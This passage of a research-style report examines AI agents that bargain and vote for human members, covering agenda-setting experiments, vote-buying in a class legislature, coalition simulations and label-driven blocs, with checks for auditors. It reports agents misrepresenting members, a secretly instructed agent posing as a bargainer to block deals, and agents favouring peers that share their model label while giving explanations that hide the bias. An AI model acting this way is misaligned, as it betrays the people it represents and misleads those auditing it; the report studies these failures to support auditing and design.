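The agenda setter made an opening offer, and the other two agents replied with counteroffers. The agenda setter then made a final offer, and all three voted on it. Ali ran this last stage twice under each rule, once showing the agents only which plans the others had named and once showing their messages as well, so the 12 conflict games produced 24 final votes under each rule.

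Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and at least one group lost points from each of them. Under unanimity only two passed, and both benefited all three groups. In the six games where the groups' interests agreed, the best plan passed every time under both rules, so the agents could at least follow the procedure.

Baron and Ferejohn's model would lead us to expect this exclusion, since an agenda setter that needs two votes has no reason to satisfy a third agent. But a well-informed agenda setter should also never end up with the fallback, because every menu contained a plan that all three agents had reason to support. The agents ended up with the fallback nine times under majority rule and 22 times under unanimity. Under unanimity, the agenda setters proposed the compromise twice, whereas choosing one of the eight plans at random would have put it to a vote about three times in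 24. The other agents didn't name it in any of their 24 counteroffers.

Across all 18 games, unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by about 5 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 2.7 to 7.6). The difference is clear for so few games, but it comes from one model.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the same agent stays excluded. The agents play workers who decide how many hours to work, while a planner sets the tax rates and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. At the end of each tax year, the workers read the candidates' platforms and elect a planner by majority vote. In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other. Those two each had a utility of around 8,000, and the third had about 25% less.

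Two of the three workers formed a minimal winning coalition and stayed together in this run. If they had been dividing money, the core would have been empty and the third worker could have lured one of them away. The third worker also lost much less than an outsider in Baron and Ferejohn's model, who gets nothing. One possible reason is that a planner who can only set tax rates cannot hand the money directly to its partner.

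The alliance may not have caused the gap. Karten and colleagues give each worker a fixed level of skill at the start of a run, so the third worker might have earned less under any planner. The two winners may also have voted alike without making a deal, which would make them a bloc rather than a coalition. The example is a single run of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its workers don't represent anyone. In another run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every tax year, and total welfare rose or fell with each new planner's taxes.

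### Compromises that never reach a vote

Under unanimity, Ali's agents mostly failed to agree. A later game, with a shorter menu and a different model, shows how this happens. Agreement required all three votes, and the agenda setter could make only one offer. Before the offer, the agent whose group stood to lose most publicly asked for the plan in the first row.

| Plan | Agenda setter's group | Requesting group | Third group | Total | Groups that gain |
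|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 3 |
| offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 2 |
| fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0 |
| alternative | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 3 |

The agenda setter offered the plan in the second row, under which the requesting group would have lost 9 points. The other two agents voted yes, but that group's agent voted no, so everyone got the fallback.

The agenda setter's offer hurt its own group, so self-interest doesn't explain it. The alternative in the last row would have given that group 57 points, 16 more than it got, and the other two agents would have had reason to accept. The offer would have made sense under majority rule, where it would have passed 2 to 1.

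The offered plan also has the highest total. If the agents could have transferred points, the agenda setter could have given the requesting group 10, for a result of 67, 43 and 71. All three groups would have done better than under the fallback, and the agenda setter's group would have gained more than from the alternative. The agents could not transfer points, so they had to find a plan on the menu that worked without transfers.

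The record of requests shows that the requesting agent had asked for an agreement that benefited everyone, but an auditor who looked only at the ballots would conclude that it had blocked an agreement.

#### Showing the agenda setter who gains

To look for a remedy, Ali first returned to the saved GPT-4.1 discussions and asked for new final offers. Some agenda setters received an aid with a count of the groups that would gain from each plan, a reminder of the number of votes needed, and an instruction to assume that agents vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 unanimous conflict games, agenda setters proposed the compromise once without the aid and nine times with it. No agents voted on these new offers.

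The next experiments added binding votes. They used Qwen3-Next-80B, after a screening test checked that it could find the best plan for its own group and vote against a plan that meant a loss when its vote would decide the outcome. This screening was sensible, because an agent that misreads a payoff table would fail for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

In each of 60 new games, Ali gave two copies of the agenda setter the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy was also told how many groups would gain from each plan. With that information, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 42 percentage points with a 95% interval of 19 to 59. The next table sorts the offers by type, and its last column gives the number expected if the agenda setter picked one of the four plans at random.

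| What the agenda setter offered | Without the counts | With the counts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best plan for its own group, which harms another | 54 | 29 | 15 |
| the compromise that pays its own group more | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| the compromise that the other agent requested | 4 | 17 | 15 |
| the fallback | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Without the counts, the agenda setter found a compromise far less often than random choice would. It nearly always proposed the plan that gave its own group the most, although that plan couldn't pass. With the counts, it found a compromise about as often as random choice would. To get the most for its group, it should have offered the second row every time, because the voters accepted every offer that benefited all three groups, but it did so in 14 of 60 games.

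The voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the agent whose group would have lost voted against each of the other 83. Their task was easier, though, because each voter saw its group's payoff from the offer next to its payoff from the fallback.

In an earlier set of 60 games, one copy of the agenda setter saw both the counts and the reminder, while the other saw neither. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 1 without this information to 37 with it. The two sets used different games, so comparing them can't show how much the reminder contributed.

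Ali's results also don't show how the agenda setter used the counts. It might have worked out how the others would vote, or just picked a plan marked with a three. Always putting the requested plan to the vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games, but Ali didn't run this rule or random choice as a separate condition.

One model played all three roles in each study, so assemblies that mix different models remain untested. Ali also designed each experiment in response to the one before, and did not correct for the number of comparisons across the programme. These problems weaken the final comparison less, because Ali fixed its games and main measure before collecting the data. The agents chose from a short menu with known payoffs, and no one has tested whether the counts help when payoffs are private or when agents write their own proposals.

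### When one agent secretly wants no deal

Sarker and colleagues studied a longer negotiation with private payoffs. Five parties, including a delivery company, a transport department and an aviation safety body, negotiate five issues in a project. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible packages. The parties take turns proposing packages for up to 15 rounds, and a package needs four of the five votes to pass. The safety body pretends to bargain but has secret instructions to prevent any agreement.

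The other four can pass a package without it. In every game, 7 to 10 packages met all four of their minimums. Even so, in the main version, where two agents were instructed to bargain hard, Gemini-2.5-Flash agents reached a deal in only 47% of games and Grok-4.1-Fast agents in 41.5%. Each percentage comes from ten series of 20 games.

The researchers then let agents carry trust scores from one game to the next. By the fifth game, the agents rated the blocker as the least trustworthy party in at least 82.5% of their assessments. The scores did not significantly raise the number of deals unless the agents also got advice on how to use them. With advice, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without trust scores. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 68.5%, came in a second version of the games with only one hard bargainer. Gemini's trust scores were more accurate than Grok's,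 but its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points and did not change significantly in the main version.

The gains came from combining scores that carried information about the blocker with advice on how to act on it. When Sarker and colleagues gave the same advice to agents whose scores were either all fixed at 0.5 or random, they found no significant improvement over agents without trust.

Deals often failed by a single vote. If the blocker votes no, a package needs the votes of all four other agents, so each of them has a veto. Among Gemini agents with trust scores, about 90% of failed games in the main version included a package that suited all four but failed because one hard bargainer also rejected it. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The agent that cast the deciding no vote recognised that it was decisive in only 0.8% of cases. In one game, an agent voted no because it expected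 two others to reject the package anyway, but one of them accepted it, and the package failed because of the agent's own vote.

Early in the game, an agent can reasonably refuse an offer if it expects a better one, even if its vote is decisive. But if all the hard bargainers keep waiting, the rounds run out and every party gets its fallback.

#### Leaving a distrusted agent out

Trust scores also changed the coalitions that agents tried to build. Without scores, at most 13% of the proposals that the researchers examined were designed to pass without a particular agent's vote. With scores and advice, 41% to 52% were. Giving up on the blocker's vote and seeking the other four is the right strategy here, since those four form a minimal winning coalition.

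When Gemini agents scored the others by a fixed list of criteria, most of the proposals they distrusted came from honest hard bargainers rather than from the blocker. The criteria lower an agent's score for rejecting proposals that most others accept, which it may do because its member has unusual needs. An assembly that carries these scores from meeting to meeting could leave out the same member every time. An auditor should compare each low score with the member's actual fallback before treating the agent as a blocker.

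Sarker and colleagues focused on two models because the others either accepted deals below their minimum or already agreed in more than 94% of games. The games had only one blocker, and it didn't change its strategy to protect its reputation. All the parties were invented, so these games test bargaining but not whether agents understand real members.

### Buying votes in the Stanford legislature

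Each agent in the Stanford class legislature represented a real student. Before class, thirty students voted yes or no on ten shareholder proposals, without knowing that their teachers would use the votes to test the agents. In class, each student told an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 how they would vote and why. The software copied the student's answers into the agent's instructions, and the agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

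On average, an agent matched its student's votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. Two agents matched all ten votes. One had been asked by its student for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and the other had been told by its student to argue with his answers. Free Systems puts the odds of two perfect scores from coin flips at about 1 in 4,600. But if every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more of thirty agents would get perfect scores in about one class in 40. The result is therefore weak evidence that these two ways of interviewing work better than others.

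A coin flip is also an easy benchmark to beat. If most students voted yes on most proposals, an agent that knew nothing about its student could score well above 50% by always voting yes. A designer should also compare agents with a rule of always voting yes.

The following week the agents met to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent started with 100 tokens and could make public statements or offer tokens for another agent's vote. Once an agent accepted an offer, the software cast that agent's vote as agreed, even if the agent later said it wanted something else. The students could read their own agent's reasoning but couldn't step in.

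One agent sold its vote on the proposal that the student it represented cared least about, and spent the proceeds on the other two. The student said he would have wanted a strategic legislator to do the same. Nobody had told the agent to trade across issues, and Free Systems accepts that the trade may have been a fluke.

Other agents served their students badly. Besides the agent that opposed its student on every issue, another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most and gave no clear reason. The student suspected she had told the agent what she believed but not how strongly. Strength of preference matters particularly for vote trading, because an agent can't distinguish good trades from bad ones without information about which issues its member cares about most.

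The most widespread oddity was that many agents in the class paid tokens to others that already agreed with them, although every agent could see the running tally. If 14 agents support a proposal and 16 oppose it, for example, the supporters need two more votes, so they should pay the two opponents that will switch for the fewest tokens.

Paying a supporter could make sense because the software enforced every deal, which locked in the supporter's vote and stopped the other side from buying it. But the students watching saw no consistent calculation behind the payments, and Free Systems found no match with the standard models of whom to pay. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the simulation, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

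#### A constitution of almost 10,000 words

Hall, who ran the class with two colleagues, had earlier built a legislature of Claude agents with different goals and personalities. In each session, the agents shared a fixed pool of tokens that was too small to meet all their goals. Hall encouraged them to write their own constitution. After twelve sessions it had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents spent nearly all their meeting time on procedural amendments instead of policy. The agents themselves raised concerns that they had created loopholes they could no longer track.

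Voting rules that a designer can easily analyse at the start may become hard to analyse after the agents have amended them for twelve sessions. By then, the thresholds and proposal rights that determine which coalitions can win may be scattered through thousands of words.

The class legislature and the earlier one were each run only once. Nobody knows whether the same agents would behave this way again, or whether their behaviour depended on the number of tokens, the pace of the session or the enforcement of deals. Free Systems suggests that twenty more runs, with deliberate changes to the set-up, would begin to answer these questions.

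### Agents that play political parties

Other researchers have compared agents with real coalition talks, where the outcome is on record but the parties' payoffs are unknown. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. In each simulation, two agents represented the two parties that formed a government in one of six European countries between 2011 and 2013. For each statement in a party's manifesto, the agents negotiated over whether the coalition agreement should include it.

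The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 100 with a measure that gives equal weight to statements that the real agreement included, partly included or left out. With GPT-3.5, the scores averaged 46.5 across the twelve parties, while random guessing would get at most about 33. But GPT-3.5 averaged 45.7 when it judged each statement without negotiation. Bargaining therefore raised the average by only 0.8 points, even though the agents received feedback based on the real agreement.

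*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. The researchers trained a separate version of the Gemma 3 model on each party's manifesto, so that the agents would argue for their parties instead of drifting towards neutral answers. A formateur, the negotiator who leads the talks and drafts the agreement, then worked through 22 policy areas with them. The researchers ran the whole simulation three times and traced each provision in the final texts back to the parties' manifestos.

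They measured influence by giving a party three points for each provision that survived intact, two for each one that the talks weakened, and one for each share in a merged provision.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 28.2% |

Gamson's rule predicts the shares in the third column. One could also predict equal shares, because each of the three parties could have brought down the coalition by leaving. Together they had 70 of the 124 seats and needed 63. The simulated shares lie between these two predictions, and the ranking was the same in all three runs.

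This doesn't show that the agents worked out their bargaining power, because the instructions for the formateur (the N-VA agent in a second role) included each party's Banzhaf index. The percentage shares also depend on the weights used in the points system. Because the researchers fixed the three parties in advance, the simulation can't test which parties would have chosen to join together.

In their early trials, a model without party training favoured the moderate parties when it acted as formateur, even though it had the same power indices. This may matter more to designers, because an assembly that gives the drafting to a supposedly neutral model should check for this bias.

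Almost 46% of the simulated provisions had a full or partial counterpart in the real agreement, but only about 10% had a full one. Gemma 3 appeared in 2025, so its training data may have included the real agreement. About 29% of the simulated provisions, including an invented target for education spending, had no source in any party's manifesto, and most of these had no counterpart in the real agreement either. In an assembly of AI representatives, such provisions would bind members even though no member had asked for them. A language model made all these classifications, and the researchers have not yet checked a sample against human judgement.

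### Where the agents match the theory

The agents come closest to the theory when majority rule lets them leave someone out. But an agent can produce this result without counting votes, by always proposing the best plan for its own group. If that plan also suits one other group, it passes under majority rule and fails under unanimity. Ali's Qwen agenda setters behaved almost exactly like this when they didn't see the counts.

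People, by contrast, tend towards the equal splits that Agranov and colleagues saw in complicated games. In their model, a proposer who is very unsure how others reason does best by offering one partner close to half. The Qwen agents did not make such cautious offers, and their groups did worse as a result.

A designer can test whether an agent considers how many votes a plan needs by giving it the same payoffs under two voting thresholds. An agent that understands the rule should propose a plan that harms one group only if the plan can pass without that group's vote. If the agent makes the same offers under both thresholds, its success under majority rule is weak evidence of its ability to bargain.

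In the theory, agents also know which votes matter, but the tested agents were poor at judging this. The Stanford agents paid for votes they already had, and Sarker and colleagues' hard bargainers rarely noticed when theirs was the deciding vote. In both cases the agents had much of the information they needed, such as the running tally or the blocker's low trust score, but didn't act on it.

This suggests that ordinary software should do the counting and show agents which plans can pass and whose votes they need. The same help might make it easier to leave groups out. In the replayed GPT-4.1 discussions, agenda setters given Ali's aid were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for their own group among those that could pass, averaged over both voting rules. Under majority rule, that plan may leave another group worse off. Ali tested the counts with binding votes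 only under unanimity, so it is still unknown how the counts affect who gets left out under majority rule.

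## Looking for blocs that come from shared models and group labels

When we count which coalitions can win, we assume that each agent decides separately. That assumption is false if some agents act as a bloc, which can have more power than its share of the votes, as the shared service did. Agents can vote alike without any deal because they run on the same model, respond to a group label, or copy what they see others do. The members of such a bloc may never have met and may want different things.

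The remedy for a bloc depends on its cause. If agents made a deal, an auditor can ask whether it served the members they represent, and a designer can ban such deals. A ban does not help when the bloc formed because the agents misread their members in the same way.

### How opinions on Habermolt came to resemble each other

When Low and colleagues described Habermolt in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. An agent there learns about its member by chatting with them. It saves what it judges important in a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation. Members can use an agent that the site hosts or connect one that they run elsewhere. The group's position then takes shape in five steps:

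1. The agent writes its member's opinion in a few sentences. It can do this alone, on a schedule the member sets, and it joins only the deliberations for which it judges its memory sufficient. A member can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews the member about that topic first.
2. An agent that thinks the existing proposals miss an important position can read everyone's opinions and write a statement for the whole group.
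3. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method. A statement that beats each of the others in a two-way comparison wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between statements.
4. When a new statement arrives, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it up or down later. There is no final round, although the person who started a deliberation can close it.
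5. Members can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time. A weekly email shows each member one recent action, chosen by a language model as the likeliest to misrepresent them.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts after software converts them to lists of numbers. Identical texts score 1.

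| Who wrote the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| hosted agent, without the member | 0.745 | 766 |
| agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| agent that had just interviewed its member on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of those agents had at least 200 characters of memory to draw on, or two or three sentences. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like the others' (a correlation of 0.15).

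The most likely explanation is that an agent with little information gives its model's usual answer. The agents are less likely to have copied each other, because the prompt for an opinion contained the member's profile but no other agent's opinion. Low and colleagues also suspect that language models in general do this, since agents hosted elsewhere wrote equally similar opinions, but they only presume that those agents used a wider range of models.

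The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 has other possible causes. The 33 interview opinions came from members who chose to be interviewed, and who may have had more unusual views or picked more divisive topics. The hosted agents were also instructed to open with a clear claim, then give the strongest reason, and never hedge, which makes opinions similar in form whatever the members think. Nobody measured how similar the members' own opinions were, so some of the agents may have agreed because their members did. Agents that word their opinions similarly can also still vote differently.

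If agents share a habit, the later steps may not remove it. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged the statements using the profiles and opinions that the agents had written, and rated Habermolt's own method the most representative. If those opinions already reflect a model's usual answer, a statement that repeats that answer will score well. The size of the advantage also varied by judge. One picked Habermolt's statement over a simple AI summary for 62% of the agents on which its verdict was consistent, and the other did so for 93%.

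Members could catch the errors, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a hosted agent ever revised one. In the few written complaints, members toned down overstated claims, added considerations that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. One member changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Every hosted agent used a prompt that forbids hedging, which we would expect to cause exaggeration. Correcting an agent's memory affects its future opinions but doesn't change its old ones.

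### What a shared error does to a majority

Suppose members are split 60 to 40 on a proposal, and each agent votes as its member would 62% of the time, like the agents in the Stanford class. On average, the larger side gets 62% of its own members' votes and, by mistake, 38% of the other side's. Its share of the total is 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 38% = 52.4%, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 4.8.

Whether that lead is safe depends on how the agents' errors are related. If each agent errs independently, the errors tend to cancel out in a large assembly. If all the agents are right or wrong together, the true majority wins when they are right, and adding more agents doesn't improve its chances.

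| Members | True majority wins outright, independent errors | True majority wins, all agents err together |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 53% | 62% |
| 300 | about 79% | 62% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 62% |

With 30 members, shared errors do no harm by this measure. The majority wins outright less often when errors are independent, partly because about one vote in seven ends in a tie. Shared errors do harm in larger assemblies, because a large assembly with shared errors is no more reliable than a single agent.

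Using several models helps less than one might expect. Suppose equal numbers of members use three models, and each model's users are split 60 to 40. Suppose also that agents on the same model err together, but independently of agents on the other models. The true majority wins when at least two of the three models are right, which happens 68% of the time. With five models, it wins 72% of the time. These gains require the models to make different mistakes, and Habermolt's externally hosted agents give some reason to doubt that they do.

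Agents may also all lean towards one side and vote wrongly only for members on the other. In an assembly of 100, an accuracy of 62% means 38 wrong votes. If all 38 come from agents of the 60 members in the majority, the majority loses 78 to 22. If all 38 come from agents of the other 40 members, the majority wins 98 to 2. An auditor who knows only the average accuracy can't tell these cases apart.

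### Agents that follow a label

A label can create a bloc even among agents that run on different models. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents in two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted agents out by a two-thirds majority until only a few remained. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained from supporting agents that shared its label.

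In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others. The researchers linked the agents in a network, with a stronger link between two agents the more often one's next vote matched the vote it had received from the other. They divided the network into clusters of agents that voted together and compared the clusters with the agents' model families. In the table, 0 means the clusters were unrelated to the families, and 1 means they matched exactly.

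| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader game | Exclusion game |
|---|---|---|---|
| no labels | true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| true family names | true families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| shuffled family names | names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| shuffled family names | true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents grouped by the names they saw, even when those names were false. The highest scores in the last row come from groups of nine in which the shuffled names still partly overlapped with the true ones. Colour labels such as teal and coral also produced factions. When agents saw true family names, groups on average needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens (units of text), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

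A strong link between two agents does not show that one persuaded the other, since both might have voted the same way anyway. The evidence that labels have an effect comes from comparing the labeled runs with the same games played without labels. Agents on the same model did not cluster in the unlabeled games, possibly because a model has no usual answer to which anonymous agent should lead. It may have one on AI policy, so shared models could still produce blocs there. The network score would also miss a habit that all the model families share.

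Group labels also affect which answers agents accept. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often 12 models gave up their own answer for a wrong one that seven peers all gave. The models switched in 13.3% of trials when nobody had a label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when the peers belonged to another group. With the arbitrary labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green", the rate for peers from another group fell to 4.2%.

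One dissenter with the correct answer did not make the model less likely to follow a wrong majority from its own group. If the dissenter came from the other group, the model followed the wrong majority more often, in 21.4% of trials. A correct objection from outside a bloc could therefore strengthen the bloc in an assembly. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects and, when there were no group labels, cut the rate of following the wrong majority to 6.7%. Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents give their own judgments before they see anyone else's.

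Members' profiles can act as labels too. In the *Truth or Tribe* experiments (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two agents gave a third different wrong answers. The third agent more often accepted the answer from the agent whose invented personality resembled its own. When the researchers hid the personality descriptions, the difference fell close to zero. AI representatives that introduce themselves with details about their members could therefore win support from agents that represent similar people, whatever the merits of their proposals.

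That attraction is sometimes reasonable. If labels such as "tenant" and "owner" show which members have interests in common, grouping by them may serve the members well. A model's name rarely shows this. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) separated a model from its name in a task where Claude Opus 4.8 could give another agent resources it could have used itself. It gave them to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to another copy of Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%.

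The agent's explanations would not have helped an auditor find the bias, because the agent usually cited efficiency when it shared with a peer labelled as Claude and its own task when it refused a peer with another label. Cassel and colleagues point out that such a bias would be unfair to people if a lender's agent gave less credit to customers whose agents ran on another model. But the bias was close to zero in two of their seven settings, and Grok 4.3 treated other copies of Grok worse than it treated other models.

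### Agents that follow what they have seen

A group label may matter less than how the agents who carry it have acted. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one agent from its own group and one from the other. Chen then gave the agents separate test decisions, varying whether each included the labels, the record of earlier rounds and the option to keep points. Favouritism is the points given to the agent from the same group minus the points given to the agent from the other.

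When agents could not keep any points, a group label alone produced median favouritism of about 6 points among the twelve OpenAI models that clearly responded to it. When agents could keep points, the median fell to about 2. The record of earlier rounds then mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen next replaced the real record with invented ones. When the invented record showed everyone splitting points evenly, favouritism was at most 1.6 points. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models did the same. On 11 models, agents also gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a stingy agent from their own group. The agents were therefore mostly copying a pattern, and those on stronger models responded more to each individual's record than to the group label.

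GPT-6 Astra shows how this can mislead a tester. In games it played from the start, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but when given an invented record in which each group favoured itself, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. An agent that treats everyone alike in a fresh trial may still join a faction in an assembly that already has them. Chen's results also depend on the prompt's wording, and rewriting it in plain prose removed the record's effect on some smaller models.

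#### Where the studies disagree

Chen's weak label effect seems to conflict with the 51% and 15% that Cassel and colleagues found, since their agent also gave something up by sharing. The designs differ in several ways, and neither study tested which difference matters:

- Chen's labels were arbitrary, while Cassel and colleagues used names of real models, including the agent's own, which may carry associations with ability or trust.
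- Chen's agents compared two recipients side by side, which makes unequal treatment obvious. The agents in the other study met one recipient at a time.
- The models were not the same. Opus 5.5, the newer Claude model in Chen's tests, showed almost no response to a bare label.

The other experiments fit Chen's account better, because the agents lost nothing personally by following the label. Soffer and colleagues used a single decision, so a record of past favours can't explain their result. It might explain the result of Del Giudice and colleagues, whose voting games ran for up to 20 or 30 rounds. A slight preference for a label in the first rounds could have become a pattern that agents then copied, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of copying.

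It is unclear which condition applies to AI representatives. A member can lose a lot from a vote that has no effect on the agent casting it. Nobody has tested whether agents treat a member's loss as they treat points of their own.

#### What breaks a group apart

Chen also added invented events to the end of the real records. In one version, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. On 12 of 15 models, the victim then gave much less even to members of its group that had not been involved. It usually kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points instead of giving them to the other side. When victims could give up 3 points to move to a neutral third group, at least 92% did so on 14 models. Without such events, no agent gave up points to leave on 13 of the models.

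The groups recovered best when the remaining agents publicly reprimanded the offenders. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group 15 rounds later was 2.3 points if nobody responded, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 if the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing. If coalitions work the same way, the victim of a broken vote trade could also withdraw support from the offender's partners, unless those partners object openly.

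Good treatment, however, kept groups together. After ten ordinary rounds, agents in groups of unequal wealth could move to another group for free. Across 2,304 such offers, agents on eight models accepted none, and agents on six more accepted at most 10%. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of agents on GPT-4o and all agents on GPT-4o-mini moved, but at most 3% did on six other models.

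Chen's conclusion that a formed group cannot be bought goes further than the test supports. Agents that moved kept the wealth they already had, so nobody was paying them to switch. In the building, C's agent offers A's agent a definite gain for dropping its deal with B. Chen's agents never faced such an offer, and they represented no one. If a member would gain from a move but its agent stays because of loyalty, the agent has made a representation error.

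An agent that switches sides may receive little at first. On 14 of 15 models, agents that had switched favoured strangers from their new group over strangers from the old one. But on 11 models, an established agent received about 9 points and a newcomer about 1.

### Why a small trial can mislead

Copying has another effect that appears only as the group grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. Each agent gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and it remembered its last five meetings. All the agents in a population used the same model. To simulate large populations, the researchers first extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory.

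When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the whole population settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Single agents had no clear preference. Interaction could even reverse a preference, as with Llama 3.1 agents, which individually favoured "straight" over "gay" but tended to settle on "gay" in groups of six or more. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of two models settled on one word and populations of the remaining two settled on the other.

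If agents make independent errors, a larger assembly is more likely to find what the majority wants. In these populations, adding agents only made the result more predictable, and that result could be one that single agents did not favour. A trial with ten agents might produce mixed results and look fair, even though the full assembly would lean the same way every time.

The comparison is limited because the agents earned points only for matching each other and had no member's wishes to defend. Flint and colleagues also did not mix models in one population. Their result is most relevant when agents have to settle on common wording or a common default and the members they represent have no strong views. A designer should test such decisions with as many agents as the assembly will have.

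### Checks that separate similarity from agreement

The auditor can start by checking which way the agents voted. When A's agent and B's agent trade votes in the building, each votes for a repair that its own household opposes, in exchange for the other's vote. Agents with a shared error vote the same wrong way on the same repair and get nothing in return. If the record is ambiguous, the auditor can rerun the decision, changing one thing at a time. If there is only one cause, the agents should respond as follows.

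| Change in the rerun | Shared model | Group label | Copying | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents run on several different models | weakens | remains | remains | remains |
| no group labels, and new aliases | remains | stops | remains | remains |
| agents see votes but can't send messages | remains | remains | remains | stops |
| agents see neither votes nor messages | remains | remains | stops | stops |

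Each rerun should start from copies of the agents' memories saved before they had any contact. Otherwise, an agent could carry an old deal into the rerun. Agents that meet often may also learn to return favours through their votes alone, and the third test would misclassify this unspoken agreement as copying. Each version also needs several runs.

#### Swapping models

The auditor can give the same interview transcripts to a model from another developer. If many votes change, the original votes depended on the model as well as on the members. If few change, the transcripts may be determining the votes, or both models may share the same tendency. To find out which, the auditor can run agents with a blank profile or another member's interview. Agents that still vote the same way are not using what their members told them.

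#### Hiding labels

Removing group names is not always enough, because agents may still recognise each other. In Chen's experiment, favouritism often continued without the labels, but on 14 of 15 models it fell to about zero once the other agents also had new aliases. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that the operator keep the model names for audits but hide them from the agents. With new aliases, however, agents can no longer reward an individual for keeping promises. A designer might use new aliases for the test and keep stable ones in the assembly if reputations prove useful.

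#### Comparing agents with their members

The auditor needs private ballots from a sample of members on the same issues, which the Stanford class collected, to test whether agents vote more alike than the people they represent. For each pair of agents, the auditor can calculate the correlation between their votes across issues and subtract the correlation between their two members' votes. A large positive difference across many pairs suggests a bloc that the members did not choose.

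Pairs of agents are especially informative when the people they represent disagree. Two such agents vote alike only when exactly one of them errs by voting against its person's view. If each agent is right 62% of the time and errors are independent, this happens 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47% of the time. A much higher figure means that something is pulling the agents to the same side. Because the agents vote on opposite sides when both are right or both are wrong, a much lower figure means that they tend to err together.

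The auditor should average over many issues and make this comparison twice, once with the votes agents cast before seeing each other's messages and once with their final votes. Agents that are already too alike in the first set probably share a model, a prompt or a reaction to labels on the proposals. If the excess similarity appears only in the second set, the discussion caused it, and the auditor can search the messages for copying or deals.

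## Measuring how far the decision is from what the members want

An auditor who finds a bloc or a deal doesn't yet know whether it hurt the members. A bad outcome can also come from the voting rule, or from agents that misread the people they represent, and each cause has its own remedy. The auditor can separate these causes by comparing four results for the same decision.

### Four results for one decision

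1. The best feasible result is the available outcome with the highest total payoff for the members.
2. The sincere result is what happens if the members vote themselves, each for what they prefer on every issue, without deals.
3. The no-deal result is what happens if their agents vote without deals.
4. The final result is what happens if their agents vote and can also make deals.

The gap between the best feasible result and the sincere one is the cost of the rule. The change from the sincere result to the no-deal result is the effect of representation, and the change from there to the final result is the effect of deals. For the three households with faithful agents, the comparison looks like this:

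| Result | Total, repairs worth 5 | Worst-off household | Total, repairs worth 8 | Worst-off household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best feasible | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| sincere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no-deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| final | -2 | -6 | 4 | -6 |

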